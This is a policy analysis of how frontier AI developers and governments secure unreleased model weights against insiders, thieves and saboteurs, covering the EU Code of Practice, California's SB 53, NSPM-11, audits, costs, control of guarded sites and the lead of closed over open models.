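The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

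Signatories to the Code must state which attackers they intend to stop, and the list must include insiders. They must run background checks on anyone who could access unreleased weights, keep a register of every device that stores the weights, let only necessary staff into data centres and inspect those sites for unauthorised people or devices. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The Code doesn't specify how many armed attackers a company must plan for or how quickly guards must respond. It also doesn't specify how much access the insiders have, so a company could arguably comply while planning only for employees who can't reach the weights.

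California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes insiders, but the company decides how strong the protection should be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, so a modest plan that the company follows is legally safer than an ambitious one that it misses.

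SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules, because a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy copied the weights and used them quietly, the company wouldn't have to tell the state. Signatories of the EU Code must report a theft within five days, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that American law also treat the theft itself as a critical incident.

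OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies starting from nothing sample wording, based mainly on the EU Code, with blanks to fill in.

The US government has offered help instead of imposing duties. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave security agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may assist with vetting staff, protecting data centres and sharing intelligence about threats. Their help with vetting could fill the largest gap in private checks, since companies can't search intelligence files. The public text, which provides for a classified annex, doesn't require any developer to accept the help or meet a standard.

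The memorandum may have more influence through government contracts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, describes a government that can't build the leading models itself and so tries to shape the companies through contracts and partnerships. The memorandum also demands that no company be able to disable a model the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which could conflict with good security. A developer that wanted to erase the encryption keys during a raid would need to agree on the procedure with the government in advance, because it would have little time to get approval once the raid began.

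On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page White House accord. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on dangerous uses and on models that hack other systems, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The firm's summary doesn't mention dishonest staff or the protection of buildings.

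| Text | Legal force | On insiders | On physical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Background checks and ways to report concerns | Restricted access and inspections |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must publish and follow their own plans | Plans must cover transfer of weights by "internal" parties | No specific duty |
| NSPM-11 | Directs agencies, not companies | Offers help with vetting | Offers help with data centres |
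| White House accord | Voluntary | None in the published summary | None in the published summary |

### Who checks

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if it has a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at other times. The Trust hadn't asked for a review of the August 2026 report, according to the blogger Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

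The policy doesn't require reviewers to try to steal anything, even in a full review, which covers the company's reasoning. A separate outside firm checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. It could find that every access request had two signatures without asking whether the second signer had read any of the requests.

Staff can also check the public risk report against the complete one, which Anthropic must share with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance could read the complete report. Anthropic said it changed the rule because the company was growing and some details were too sensitive to share so widely. The change reduces the chance of a leak, but also the number of people who could notice a misleading public version.

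A company that assesses its own security can also be lenient. In the spring Anthropic set a goal of designing an extremely secure research environment, then moved the deadline from May to September to work on more ordinary improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had not focused on the matching physical controls. Outsiders know about the delay and the omission only because Anthropic disclosed them, and it deserves credit for that.

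Anthropic also plans to record all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. In non-binding plans from October 2024, it said it would sweep its offices for listening devices and test its physical security with mock intruders. It hasn't published results that would let outsiders judge how well either measure works.

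The auditors promised in the White House accord could improve on this if they check what a company's most trusted engineers could take, as well as whether its controls work as designed. An auditor who checks only the controls can pass a company whose design ignores those engineers. Crowell & Moring report that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

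Nevo wants the government to run the tests. Teams from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's cyber command would attack important AI systems every quarter. They would use break-ins, deception and software flaws that nobody else knows about, and some would start with an employee's login. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. These exercises would resemble the NRC's mock attacks of recent years more closely than anything developers have announced. The NRC, however, is moving towards letting nuclear plants run their own exercises.

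### The case for a rapid effort

Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues that the United States should begin a two- to three-year programme to develop the means to reach SL5. AI already writes much of the software at large companies, and the armed forces increasingly depend on AI. He thinks that if national security suddenly depended on keeping these systems from a hostile state, the country would be years away from being able to do so.

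He argues that companies won't solve the problem themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first reason can matter. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a security measure would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The measure is worth $50 million a year to the developer and about $1.05 billion a year to society as a whole. If it costs $200 million a year, the developer won't buy it without a law or a subsidy, even though the benefit to society is about five times the cost.

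Nevo's programme would mostly create options. Engineers would design secure chips, test them at small pilot sites and train staff, and the government could decide later whether to require any of these measures. In an emergency, a pilot site could also securely hold a model whose dangers became clear only after training. Developing the measures wouldn't force anyone to use them, which answers some of the worry about slowing research. But developers would eventually have to accept the drawbacks of using them or leave their models exposed.

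He also wants government agencies to develop vetting for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary. The nuclear industry offers a precedent, since NRC rules require plants to screen workers in ways that an ordinary employer couldn't. Selected staff would get faster security clearances so that officials could warn them about specific threats. Anyone who could undermine a system's security alone might also get special protection.

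The main argument for government guards is that the law limits what private guards can do. Companies also have little information about who might be planning an attack. Government guards would be hard to justify at every data centre, because many hold nothing dangerous. The sites that hold the most dangerous models are a better place to start.

### What it would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers the buildings and everything in them, so it overstates the cost of the security, which is only the extra cost over that of ordinary data centres with the same computers. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this extra cost, or of the cost of moving a company from SL3 to SL4.

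Guards are cheap by comparison. Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed police force that protects civil nuclear sites, costs more than £100 million a year, and the sites' operators pay most of it. The force covers about ten sites and shipments of nuclear material, so the cost is roughly £10 million per site a year. An AI data centre would have different needs, but even several times that sum would be small compared with the price of its chips.

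The larger cost is probably lost research time, but RAND's experts didn't put a number on it.

Anthropic may soon be able to show how much extreme security reduces productivity. It has built prototypes of its main research systems under such security and run real work on them to measure the loss, but it hasn't released the results. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it was planning to soon run some models in isolated environments to answer questions. This fits Nevo's proposal to begin with sites that use models and leave training until later.

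A security measure that nobody can work with may also reduce security, because staff look for ways around it. If Anthropic published its measurements, even as rough percentages, it would help other developers choose the measures that give the most protection for each hour of work lost.

### Who would control the guarded models

If a few guarded sites hold the most capable models, whoever controls those sites gains power. Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale sites and that companies help run them, as contractors run the national laboratories. Because the government would control vetting, it would also influence who could work there.

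Nguyen describes a recent dispute that illustrates this concern. Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. If the Pentagon had also owned Anthropic's data centre and vetted its engineers, the company would have had much more to lose by refusing.

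Weak security doesn't prevent a concentration of power either, because it gives power to whoever steals the model, likely a foreign state or a criminal group that answers to no voters or courts. A better remedy is to divide the security work among separate bodies. One agency could vet staff, with a right of appeal, another could test the site, and a third body could hold a key needed to turn the safeguards off. Nguyen argues that Congress should write the main limits into law, because a president can easily replace a memorandum, as happened when NSPM-11 replaced its predecessor.

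The division of jobs would have to survive a crisis. Officials who believe a rival is about to overtake them will want to suspend slow procedures, and the public may agree. They would find the outside key the hardest part to overrule.

### What a lead of four months is worth

A thief may not need to steal a model if an equally good one will soon be free. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anybody can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a developer that spends billions protecting a model gets about four months before a similar model is available to everyone.

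This is a strong objection to expensive protection for old models. A developer could reasonably relax the rules for a model once open models match its dangerous abilities, and have the guards and approvers focus on its successor. But a thief who wanted to stay four months ahead of the public would have to steal a new model several times a year, and strong security could stop each attempt.

The value of four months depends on how much other people can get done in that time. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders get access first. If they fix half the remaining flaws every two months, they will have fixed 75 per cent after four months. If they need a year to fix half, they will have fixed only about 21 per cent. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

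Four months helps much less against a biological weapon, because governments need years to stockpile protective equipment or install better ventilation. Still, if a closed model proves able to help a beginner with a dangerous step, officials have about four months' warning to prepare for an open model that can do the same.

A short lead also makes it harder to justify security that slows research, if the aim is to stay ahead. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a rival will steal a developer's model and wipe out a four-month lead. The expected loss is 1.2 months a year. Security that stopped every theft but slowed research by 10 per cent would set the developer back by the same 1.2 months. If the chance of theft were 10 per cent, a slowdown of more than about 3 per cent would lose more time than it saved. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else,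 which is the main reason for guarding the weights from terrorists.

Epoch AI's estimate is an average across general abilities, so it doesn't show how far open models trail in a particular skill, such as planning work with viruses. It also measures the gap from publicly known models. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and if the usual gap applied to that model, thieves who took it on the first day would have had about five and a half months before an open model caught up.

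The gap could also change. In late 2024 Epoch AI put it at about a year, though by a different method. If developers of open models keep up partly by distillation, guarding the weights won't slow them. NSPM-11 asks agencies to help companies resist distillation as well as theft. Governments might also persuade developers not to publish weights above a certain level of danger, which would make guarding closed models much more valuable.

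The objection has little bearing on sabotage. If somebody secretly alters the model a hospital or an army uses, or burns down a data centre, the existence of an open model doesn't undo the harm. These risks justify decent guards, a second site and controls on changes to the weights, even for a model that anyone can match.

Safeguards-off models are only partly a special case. Anyone can strip the refusals from an open model, so once open models contain the same dangerous knowledge as a closed one, a stolen safeguards-off version of the closed model offers a thief little more than convenience.

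The exception is a model with knowledge that open models lack, such as one that a developer has trained on restricted virus data for a test. Removing an open model's refusals doesn't add missing knowledge, so the test model could stay ahead of every open model in this area for years, even if it were worse at everything else. The developer should guard it for as long as the data remains restricted, or delete it when the test is over.
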